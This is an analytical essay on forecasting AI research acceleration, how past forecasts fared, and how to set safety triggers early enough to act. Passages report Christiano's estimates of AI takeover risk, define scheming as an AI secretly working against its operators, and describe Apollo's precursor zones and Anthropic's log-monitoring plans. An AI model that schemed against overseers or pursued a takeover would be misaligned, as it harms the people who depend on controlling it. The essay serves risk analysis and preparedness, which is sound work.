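If the feedback is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself, f is between 0.1 and 0.2. The original unit then leads to a total of only 1.11 to 1.25 units. If f were 0.5, the total would be 2, and if f were 1 or more, the total would have no limit. Progress could still be very fast with a weak loop, because people and companies keep adding chips, money and ideas from outside it.

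Cotra's extrapolation requires AI to speed up research more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down. Naam expects the slowdown to be larger. How much weight to give each view depends largely on how much the overall pace increases when researchers work faster, because they still have to wait for computing power to test their ideas.

Estimates of that effect vary widely. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic estimated that this gain would have to be roughly ten times larger to double overall progress. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought a fourfold gain would make overall progress 1.75 times as fast. The table also includes Cotra's estimate. Its last column is based on the simplifying assumption that overall pace rises as a fixed power of productivity, which Anthropic,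 Greenblatt and Cotra may not share.

| Estimate | Researchers' productivity | Overall pace | Pace if productivity rose 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about 40 times | 2 times | 2.4 times |
| Cotra | about 10 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| Greenblatt | 4 times | 1.75 times | 6.4 times |

By October, Anthropic's staff were reporting a twelvefold gain. By the same formula, the company's estimate would imply progress 1.6 times as fast, and Greenblatt's would imply 2.7 times. Both are within METR's range of 1.3 to 3. METR's findings therefore make a large effect from AI more plausible, but they don't show which estimate is right or whether the effect will keep growing.

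METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, it says it saw no evidence of significant ones in algorithms, data or computing power over the next twelve months, which supports Cotra's position. But METR's view changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident in its final assessment.

In November, Naam cited work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. Their analysis does not establish how much of the acceleration came from AI. It may be compatible with METR's finding that training compute did not accelerate, because a company can also spend more on staff and experiments. When budget growth slows, the acceleration should weaken if spending is the main cause, but progress should keep speeding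 up if the main cause is AI feedback.

### Whether software tasks represent messier work

A forecast based on METR's trend applies most directly to tasks like those METR used. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says engineers and business people widely share the chart, often to suggest that AI will soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. That prediction also assumes that office work resembles software tasks with clear goals. When METR first published the trend in 2025, it noted that models could not reliably do even relatively low-skill computer work, such as remote executive assistance.

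In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR used less detailed data to look for similar trends in other fields, including self-driving cars and agents that operate a computer through its screen. Horizons for operating a computer were much shorter than for software tasks but grew at a similar rate, while self-driving improved more slowly. The growth was therefore not limited to software, but a forecaster can't assume that another field will have the same horizon or doubling time.

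Software is probably ahead because its results are easy to check automatically, which suits reinforcement learning. Training a model to choose a new research direction is harder, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review he wasn't surprised models did badly on METR's new open-ended tasks, and that he welcomed METR's attempt to measure more creative work.

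Naam estimates that the 80% horizon for real work inside AI companies is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's tasks were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

Part of this difference comes from the people used for comparison. METR timed generally skilled programmers, but an expert who already knows a project can be up to ten times faster. A full tenfold difference in speed would reduce Naam's gaps to about threefold and fourfold. The rest could come from unclear instructions, large existing programs and results that are hard to check.

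OpenAI's own figures allow a rough check on the growth rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' estimated success on tasks that take people two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting METR's kind of curve to the midpoints of those ranges gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Approximate doubling time |
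|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 18 months |

By this calculation, the length of tasks that agents could complete half the time grew almost as fast at OpenAI as in METR's tests, but the length they could complete 80% of the time hardly grew at all. This supports Naam's claim of slow progress at the 80% threshold, but he would have reached a quite different conclusion at 50%. The fit is crude because it uses only two success rates per month and the 80% horizons lie far outside the data. Researchers may also have given agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

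Success rates also varied widely between related kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Someone preparing for AI that can automate research should therefore forecast each kind of work separately. People may not be able to leave the whole process to agents until the agents can do every essential kind of work, even if their average horizon is already long enough.

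## Asking forecasters, and how past forecasts turned out

Extrapolating a trend requires a series of past measurements, which many questions about AI don't have. Nobody can extrapolate to an event that has never happened, such as an AI agent running a criminal business on its own. A series can also end because further measurement becomes too difficult, and Kinniment and colleagues find that skills relevant to AI research are already getting harder to measure. Other events depend on people's decisions, such as whether a parliament passes a law or a company publishes a model's weights. In these cases someone has to make a judgement, and others need a way to assess how good it is.

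### Turning a judgement into a score

People who disagree about a forecast beforehand should be able to agree afterwards on whether it came true. "Will AI transform hacking by 2028?" is too vague for that. A better question is "Will any publicly available model solve 90% of Cybench, with one attempt per task, by the end of 2027?", which specifies the benchmark, the score, the number of attempts and the date.

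For some of the most discussed milestones, it is harder to tell when they have been reached. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines that arrival as the point when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. No company is likely to face exactly this choice, so observers will have to infer what one would do.

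Many forecasts also have a condition, such as "if nobody deliberately slows AI down". Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance without a slowdown and 10% with one, and thinks there is a 70% chance of no slowdown. The overall probability is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%. If a slowdown does happen, nobody can score the 60%, so the forecaster should define in advance what counts as one. Amodei asked the industry in September 2026 to "slow the pace" of improvement, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. People could easily argue later about whether companies had complied.

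The forecaster then gives a probability, p, and the usual way to grade it is the Brier score:

score = (p − o)²

Here o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make better forecasts, asked participants in a tournament whether an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, gave this a 2.3% chance on average, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The squared error was (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 for the superforecasters' average and 0.84 for the experts', both far worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of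 50%.

If the systems had failed, the two scores would have been 0.0005 and 0.007, and both groups would have looked excellent. A single question is therefore weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, and a meaningful average requires dozens. Even dozens of questions about AI may amount to only a few independent tests, because faster-than-expected progress makes many forecasts wrong at once.

Under this formula, forecasters get their lowest, and so best, expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 30%, 0.25 by saying 50%, and 0.30 by saying 0%.

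### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores on several AI tests. *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) compares their first forecasts with the results. On MATH, a set of competition math problems, the best model had scored about 7%, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022. The best score by then was 50.3%, close to what they had expected for 2025. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, they expected 57% and the best model scored 67.5%.

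Google published the 50.3% result on the day the forecasts fell due. If it had waited until July, the forecasters would have looked much better, so a miss on one date can exaggerate how wrong people were about the pace. The forecasters also overestimated progress on a test of recognising images altered to fool the model, where they expected 70% and the best model scored 67%.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since surveyed a standing panel of experts. Scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming-contest problems, again rose faster than the panel expected. In 2026, the Institute said recent benchmark results suggested that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

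Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd included his own forecasts from March 2025. He correctly predicted that four sources of progress, including reinforcement learning and longer thinking, would keep working, but his numbers for the end of 2026 were too low.

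The ranking may partly reflect the period it covers. When progress is faster than most people expect, whoever expected the fastest progress will look most accurate, whether or not they had good reasons. We would also need to compare forecasts from a slow period to know whether company leaders forecast better than experts or are simply more optimistic.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described month by month how AI might automate its own development and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year, and that their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median had already moved from 2027 to 2028 when they published the scenario in April 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says they kept the original date partly because changing it would have been annoying.

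A forecaster's most likely year and median can be years apart. Someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance, and each of the following years 15%, considers 2027 the most likely year but has a median at the end of 2029. Readers of a vivid story set in 2027 will probably remember only the most likely year.

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It found that most of the qualitative predictions were on track, but that the measures it could quantify had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, the scenario expected AI agents to score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best models scored about 75% that August. The forecasters graded their own predictions, but anyone can check a prediction this specific.

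At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's first superhuman coder would arrive 35 months after publication instead of 23, in about March 2028 rather than March 2027. Being wrong by one year in a forecast of about two years is not bad for such an unusual claim, but a year is a long time for anyone deciding when a safeguard must be ready.

Company leaders have missed dates too. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Fourteen months later, Anthropic, one of the heaviest users of AI for programming, said Claude wrote over 80% of its merged code. In April 2024 Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than the smartest human, probably by the end of 2025 and within two years at most. This did not happen by either date.

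Todd suggests that if a company leader expects something in six months, we should assume it will take six to 18. Amodei's prediction roughly fits this rule. These leaders see unreleased models, which should help their forecasts, but they also have an incentive to impress investors. A correction based on their past forecasts accounts for both without guessing at their motives.

### How forecasts moved after METR's report

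METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, surprised even people who expected rapid progress. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts within a week. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's figures implied progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Less than three months earlier, they had run their forecasting model with each member's own assumptions. Even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, such a speed-up by November had less than a 4% chance. The new estimate also put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario that had predicted faster benchmark progress in 2025 than actually occurred.

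The team had moved in the wrong direction on exactly this point. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's previous model had. A large part of the reason was that they now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. Kokotajlo's medians have since moved back:

| Time of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
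|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| Start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
| Spring 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |

A Superhuman AI Researcher is a harder milestone than an Automated Coder. It arrives when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. Mowshowitz reports that Lifland's median for it moved even further, from about 2030 to 2027. All these November dates assume that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI down.

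A model becomes less credible when something happens that it gave a very low probability. Suppose someone was 80% confident in a model that gave the speed-up a 4% chance, and 20% confident in a rival that gave it 40%. Once the speed-up happens, their confidence in the rival should rise to 0.2 × 0.4 / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.04), or about 71%. The shift should be smaller when the speed-up is in doubt, as it is here because Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence. Forecasters also had poor information in August. KSL reports METR's view that the risk report Anthropic published that month understated the acceleration.

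Lifland and colleagues reached their new dates in several ways:

- Extending the recent pace in a straight line, with no further acceleration, gives a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI carries out gives late 2027.
- Extending the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only the runs of their old model that match METR's estimate gives a median of February 2027.

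The last method deserves the least weight. Fewer than 4% of the runs with Kokotajlo's assumptions had reached the speed-up METR found, so the new date comes from a small, atypical set of runs of a model that had just failed. The date also moved later when the team required the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May. The team published quickly because they considered the subject urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

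Nearly all of the methods rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI found in late November that its models' rate of progress had increased only slightly, on a measure similar to METR's. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He agrees that people should expect faster progress, but worries that some now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility.

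### Christiano's Hinton Lectures

Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at a US government institute, gave the most discussed warnings that month in the Hinton Lectures, a yearly series in Toronto. He recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking for himself. BetaKit (2026) reports that he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him comparing anyone trying to stop them, even the president, to a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

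His argument relies on an analogy with mathematics. He believes that AI produced more advances in mathematics in October 2026 than the whole previous decade had, and that machine learning research could speed up in the same way. He accepts that machine learning research is messier and needs more computing power for experiments, but points out that AI companies are investing far more in automating it than in automating mathematics. The analogy is weakest for machine learning ideas that only an expensive training run can test, since a computer can check a mathematical proof.

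Several of Christiano's estimates circulated at the same time. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) gives one in its title. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nothing slows AI down. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he puts the risk of a takeover at about 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

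These figures are compatible because the first is for a takeover next year, the second for a system that could carry one out, and the third for a takeover at any time under careless development. The 10% and one-in-three forecasts may assume different policies, so we can't divide one by the other to conclude that such a system would take over 30% of the time.

Scores will hardly help to judge a 10% forecast of catastrophe. If no takeover happens next year, Christiano's Brier score will be 0.01, and someone who called a takeover impossible will score 0. Checking his forecasts of earlier steps will be more informative, especially whether machine learning research speeds up as mathematics did.

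### Why forecasts are so far apart

Other groups expect general AI years or decades later. Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, combines answers from about 1,800 people on its easier question about general AI and about 1,900 on its harder one. The Forecasting Research Institute published its panel's latest dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

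| Forecast | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
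| Institute's experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050 |

Differing definitions explain part of the spread. Metaculus' harder question requires, among other things, a system that can assemble a model car from instructions, so slow progress in robotics could delay the date it is met. The Institute's definition is also demanding, because a single occupation where AI falls short would postpone the date.

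But different definitions can't explain the largest gap between the forecasts. The AI Futures Project's forecasters think their milestone may well arrive more than 20 years before the Institute's median date, even though it requires AI to beat top experts rather than 90% of professionals, which is if anything harder.

Adjusting for the forecasts' assumptions doesn't close the gap either. The Institute's dates assume that general AI arrives before 2100, which its median expert considered 80% likely. Without that assumption, the dates would be later. Someone who gives general AI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it does, gives it only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050. The AI Futures Project's forecasts for 2027 would also become later if they allowed for a deliberate slowdown, but probably not by decades unless the slowdown were very long.

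The Institute asked its panel in April and May, six months before METR's report, and some members would surely give earlier dates now. Its experts' record of forecasting benchmark results is another reason to expect general AI sooner than 2050. But that record doesn't justify adopting the earliest date, because a model can do well on a benchmark long before it can do a job, and OpenAI's data on everyday research, which Naam emphasises, show slower gains than *AI 2027* predicted.

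The groups are also partly self-selected. People who think AI will soon transform the world are more likely to join an organisation that forecasts it, while sceptics may not think the question deserves their time. Those who expect a takeover often know each other well, and Mother Jones mentions that Cotra and Christiano are married. Either could still be right, but their forecasts are not two independent opinions.

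Averaging many forecasts reduces only the errors that forecasters don't share. If they all rely on METR's report and it is wrong, their average will be wrong too. Suppose each person's error in a date typically has an independent part of four years and a shared part of three, which combine to five years (the square root of 4² + 3²). Averaging 16 forecasts shrinks the independent part to one year but leaves the shared part at three, so the typical error is still 3.2 years, and adding more forecasters could never reduce it below three.

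### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can answer thousands of questions cheaply, so they might provide forecasts where a panel of people would be too expensive. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), by Halawi, Steinhardt and colleagues, describes a system that searched the news, weighed the arguments and gave a probability. Its average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the combined forecasts of people on the same questions.

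ForecastBench, a test that the Forecasting Research Institute updates with new questions, tracks how quickly language models are closing the gap with superforecasters. In October 2025, superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.081 and the best language model had 0.101, where lower is better. By extending the trend, the Institute estimated that models would catch up around November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

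A model's score on past events can be misleading, because its training data may include the outcomes. ForecastBench avoids this by using only questions about events that haven't happened yet. But results for long-range questions take years to arrive, so the good scores come mostly from short-range ones. A model that is good at predicting next month's interest rate may be no better than people at predicting superintelligence.

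A thousand copies of one model also share nearly all their errors because they learned from the same text. They may even repeat the opinions of the human forecasters they are supposed to check. AI forecasters should therefore be most useful for narrow questions where people can soon check the forecasts, such as next quarter's score on a coding test.

### Practical rules for using forecasts

Someone who relies on a forecast should ask for a range of dates with probabilities. A hospital that takes nine months to prepare for a new kind of attack needs to know the chance that the attack will be possible within that time. A median date of 2029 is little help, because the chance could be 2% or 20% with the same median.

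Short-term forecasts deserve more trust than long-term ones, and they also help to test the long-term ones. If one person expects superintelligence in 2027 and another expects it in 2050, they should be able to name something unusual that only the first expects to happen by the spring. If they can't, their disagreement will remain untested until 2027.

Forecasters should date every revision and keep the old versions online. Kokotajlo's median forecasts moved later and then earlier, a record that is awkward for him but lets others compare each change with the evidence available at the time. If a forecaster nearly always revises in the same direction, readers can reasonably adjust the next forecast further in that direction.

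Published scores matter more than reputation, as long as they cover every question and include a simple comparison. If lower scores are better, a forecaster who averages 0.10 on questions where a trend line scores 0.08 has not improved on the trend line. Where a group has made the same error for years, as the Institute's experts have by underestimating benchmark scores, it makes sense to correct for it on similar questions. The correction should be small for other kinds of question, because the same experts may still be right about how slowly hospitals and parliaments change.

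## Setting a trigger early enough to act

Even with a good forecast, a hospital that needs nine months to prepare for AI-driven attacks has to decide when to begin. People tend to put off expensive decisions, so it helps to agree on a trigger beforehand. Work on the safeguard then starts once the best model reaches a stated score.

### Working back from the danger

The calculation starts from a dangerous capability that testers can recognise. Suppose security experts conclude that an agent becomes dangerous at a 50% time horizon of 40 hours, because breaking into a hospital network takes a professional about a week. The safeguards take six months to put in place, and horizons double every four months. Capability rises by one and a half doublings while the defenders work, so they have to start when it is that far below the danger level:

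trigger = D / 2^(R / T)

The trigger is D / 2^(R/T), where D is the dangerous horizon, R is the response time and T is the doubling time. Here D is 40 hours and R is 1.5 times T, so the trigger is 40 / 2^1.5, or about 14 hours. A margin of one doubling, in case the forecast is wrong, lowers it to about 7 hours.

| Doubling time | Trigger without margin | Trigger with one doubling of margin |
|---|---|---|
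| 7 months | 22 hours | 11 hours |
| 4 months | 14 hours | 7 hours |
| 3 months | 10 hours | 5 hours |
| 2 months | 5 hours | 2.5 hours |

The trigger falls quickly as the pace rises, because six months then contains three doublings instead of one and a half. GPT-5 had already passed the lowest value in the table in August 2025. When the calculated trigger is below what current models can do, the best time to start has passed, and the defenders need a safeguard that takes less time to put in place.

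Few developers publish how long their safeguards take to develop, but Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives one dated example. On 19 February 2026, the company set a goal of finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) at least as well as all the participants in its bug-bounty programme combined. It set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and finished on 6 October, after seven and a half months instead of just over ten. If the danger begins at 40 hours and the doubling time is four months, the planned date would put the trigger at about 6.6 hours and the actual date at about 11. The longer estimate was sensible to plan with, because Anthropic had warned that this was a research problem whose progress might be hard to predict.

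R also has to include the time defenders take to learn that a model has passed the trigger. If testers examine models every three months and need a month to report, this may take four months. That delay alone uses up the whole margin, raising R to ten months and lowering the trigger from 14 hours to 7.

Defenders can set the trigger later by doing part of the work in advance. If they build the safeguard now and need only a month to switch it on, they can wait until models reach about 34 hours. Fewer alarms will then be false, because less can change in a month than in six.

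### How large the margin should be

A margin of one doubling protects the defenders as long as the doubling time stays above 2.4 months. The margin also has to cover sudden jumps, and one may have happened in 2026. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Claude Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that would take a human expert more than 40 hours, so its horizon probably exceeded 40 hours too. Three tasks is a very small sample, and METR estimated only that the horizon was "at least 16 hours". The next table assumes that the article is right and that the danger level of 40 hours was reached when this model was announced in April 2026. It uses METR's earlier measurements to show which model would have set off each trigger.

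| Trigger | First model to reach it | Date | Warning before April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 hours | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | None |
| 7 hours | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 2 months |
| 5 hours | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 months |
| 2.5 hours | GPT-5 | August 2025 | 8 months |

Only the lowest trigger would have left six months for the safeguards. The 5-hour row is borderline, since METR later lowered its values for recent models by up to 20%. A margin of one doubling would have been too small, even though it looks generous on a smooth trend line, because a single model raised the time horizon from 12 hours to over 40.

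However, the lowest trigger can make defenders start too early. If horizons had kept doubling every four months, going from 2.5 hours to 40 would have taken sixteen months, and the defenders would have started ten months before they needed to. How early to start depends on what the safeguard costs and what it prevents.

### When an uncertain forecast justifies acting

It is worth acting early when

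p > C / L

where p is the chance that waiting would make the safeguard too late, C is the extra cost of acting now, and L is the loss that acting would prevent.

Suppose the best model has reached 10 hours, two doublings below the danger level. A forecaster gives five possible doubling times, and the hospital can either start now or wait three months for the next test.

| Doubling time | Probability | Danger arrives after | Start now, ready in 6 months | Start in 3 months, ready in 9 |
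|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 10% | 4 months | Late | Late |
| 3 months | 20% | 6 months | In time | Late |
| 4 months | 40% | 8 months | In time | Late |
| 6 months | 20% | 12 months | In time | In time |
| 8 months | 10% | 16 months | In time | In time |

Waiting raises the chance of being late from 10% to 70%, so p is 60%. The fastest case does not count towards p, because the safeguard would be late either way. If the next test were two months away instead of three, a safeguard started after it would still be ready in time if the doubling time were four months, and p would be only 20%. More frequent tests therefore make waiting safer.

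Suppose that starting today costs the hospital $1 million that it might save by waiting, and that the safeguard would prevent a loss of $20 million. The ratio is 5%, so the hospital should start. If the safeguard would prevent only a tenth of that loss, the ratio rises to 50%, and the hospital should wait for a test that is two months away, but not for one that is three months away. People who argue from the size of a catastrophe often don't adjust for how much of it the safeguard would prevent, but a safeguard that would prevent none of it is not worth building.

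### False alarms

Suppose testers check every quarter, and the danger is within reach in 5% of quarters. Their test detects it in 90% of those quarters and gives a false alarm in 10% of the others. In 400 checks they would raise 18 true alarms and 38 false ones, so about a third of the alarms would be real. Acting on an alarm would still be right for the hospital, where acting costs 5% of the loss it would prevent, but not for a government whose only response was to close an industry for a year, if that cost half as much as the loss it would prevent.

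A sensible plan therefore starts measures that need few resources at the first alarm and saves those that need many for a confirmed alarm. If a second test has the same accuracy as the first and its errors are independent, about four in five confirmed alarms will be real. The errors won't be independent if both tests use the same flawed tasks. Confirmation also takes time, and with a four-month doubling time, the trigger has to be about 16% lower for each month it takes. People who have responded to three false alarms may also ignore the next one.

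Whether an alarm is false can depend on what the trigger measures. When Anthropic's scores jumped in spring 2026, Todd considered several explanations besides AI speeding up research, including an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos costs about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. A one-off jump from extra compute would be a false alarm for a trigger on pace, but not for a trigger on the level of capability, because a 40-hour agent is just as dangerous if its developer got there by spending more.

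### Earlier signs of a different kind

In the hospital example, the warning is a lower value of the same measure. That isn't possible for a capability with no useful scale, such as scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against the people who run it. For such capabilities, Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes looking for "but for" skills, the simpler skills without which a model could not do the dangerous thing. It arranges them in successive zones that run from basic abilities to a red line, where the risk becomes unacceptable.

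Developers would report a precursory skill as soon as they identified it, before releasing the model. Government AI safety institutes would collect these reports, apply tighter security to those about skills closer to the red line, and warn other institutes that could keep the information secure. Companies could also attach their own safeguards to each zone. Apollo Research would like standards bodies to agree on the list eventually, and suggests that the Frontier Model Forum lead work on a preliminary consensus.

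If a skill really is necessary for a dangerous capability, models can't acquire the capability before the skill. But the zones don't show when the capability will arrive. Models may acquire a necessary skill years earlier, so that the alarm comes far too soon, or they may acquire the last three skills in a single training run, which leaves no time to act. A person might also supply the missing skill, so that a criminal with a weak model gets past a step the model could not manage alone.

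To turn a zone into a trigger, someone has to estimate how long models usually take to get from that zone to the red line. For some evidence, testers could take a task that models now do well, list the skills it requires, and use older models to check how many months passed between models first showing each skill and first completing the task.

### What developers have tied themselves to

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023, required the company to test for dangerous capabilities whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. The company designed the tests to give warning while dangerous capabilities were still about a sixfold increase in effective compute away.

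A margin set as a fixed multiple of compute lasts fewer months when progress speeds up. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a sixfold margin lasts almost ten months. A model that falls just short of the warning level will be tested again within three months, so Anthropic would have at least six months' notice. At twice that pace, the margin lasts less than five months and the notice shrinks to under two. Later versions of Anthropic's policy lengthened the interval between tests to six months, which would be longer than the entire margin at the doubled pace.

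The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise, Anthropic had to put the required safeguards in place first. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the earlier policy as a binary trigger: Anthropic would stop training at a threshold unless it could be certain of safety. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with more flexible responses. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

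Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the new version drops the checkpoints based on effective compute, requires nothing to happen before a release, and lets Anthropic judge whether its own safety arguments are good enough. He also thinks a report every three to six months is slow for a company that releases a model about every two months. Anthropic replies that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones set the pace. Both points can be right, since a company may have good reasons not to bind itself even though this gives outsiders less reason to rely on its triggers.

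OpenAI has acted on a trigger without proof that a model had reached it. Its threshold for "High" biological capability was that a model could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". When it released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, it said it lacked definitive evidence of this but would apply the safeguards as a precaution, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. The agent had answered four of ten questions correctly on a hard biology test, compared with 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3. One safeguard was to scrutinize every biology prompt more closely before the model answered. This is a small burden compared with the harm it might prevent, so even a modest probability that the model had reached the threshold justified it.

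The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also includes a pace threshold for its "Critical" level of AI self-improvement. A model reaches this level if it produces a generational improvement in a fifth of the time one took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. The framework treats this as a lagging sign and pairs it with a leading one, a research agent better than human scientists. A company that waited for the lagging sign would already have gone through several generations of models in a few months.

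Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any of their existing ones, and to explain their assumptions. They can give a range of dates or probabilities. A developer can work backwards from this estimate, but it becomes a trigger only if the developer also states how long the safeguards for that tier will take and starts on them in time.

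### A threshold on pace itself

METR criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report partly for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially long before automating it fully. METR recommended gathering evidence that would give earlier warning. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in its staff survey as a negative answer, but it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low.

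Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has a threshold for both situations. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in progress. The acceleration has to satisfy several conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress.
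- The new rate must be double both the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations.
- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
- The trend must seem "likely to lead to even greater acceleration" if it continues.

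Anthropic defines a doubling in the rate of progress as one year bringing the gains that would normally take two. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year at double the rate. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, so Kwa's estimate that coding agents had more than doubled that productivity by the second quarter of 2026 doesn't show that the company had reached the threshold.

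Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop training. The company plans ambitious security research and systematic checks of how its models tend to behave. It also plans an "eyes on everything" system that logs all critical development work and uses AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. If a risk report on models past the threshold is heavily redacted, it needs a full outside review. Anthropic promises to delay development only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, and then only until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

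These measures take time too, and Rodriguez understands that Anthropic means to have them in place by the time it reaches the threshold. If so, doubled progress is the danger level in the calculation, and work on the measures has to begin well before progress doubles. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds with less demanding measures. It finished one of the planned measures, the search for jailbreaks, in early October.

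### How the threshold came to be met

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's August risk report as putting the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document released with the model in September, gave a factor of at least 1.5. On 26 October Anthropic filed a prospectus for its share offering, warning that it might not identify a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred". A week later it amended the prospectus to admit that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold.

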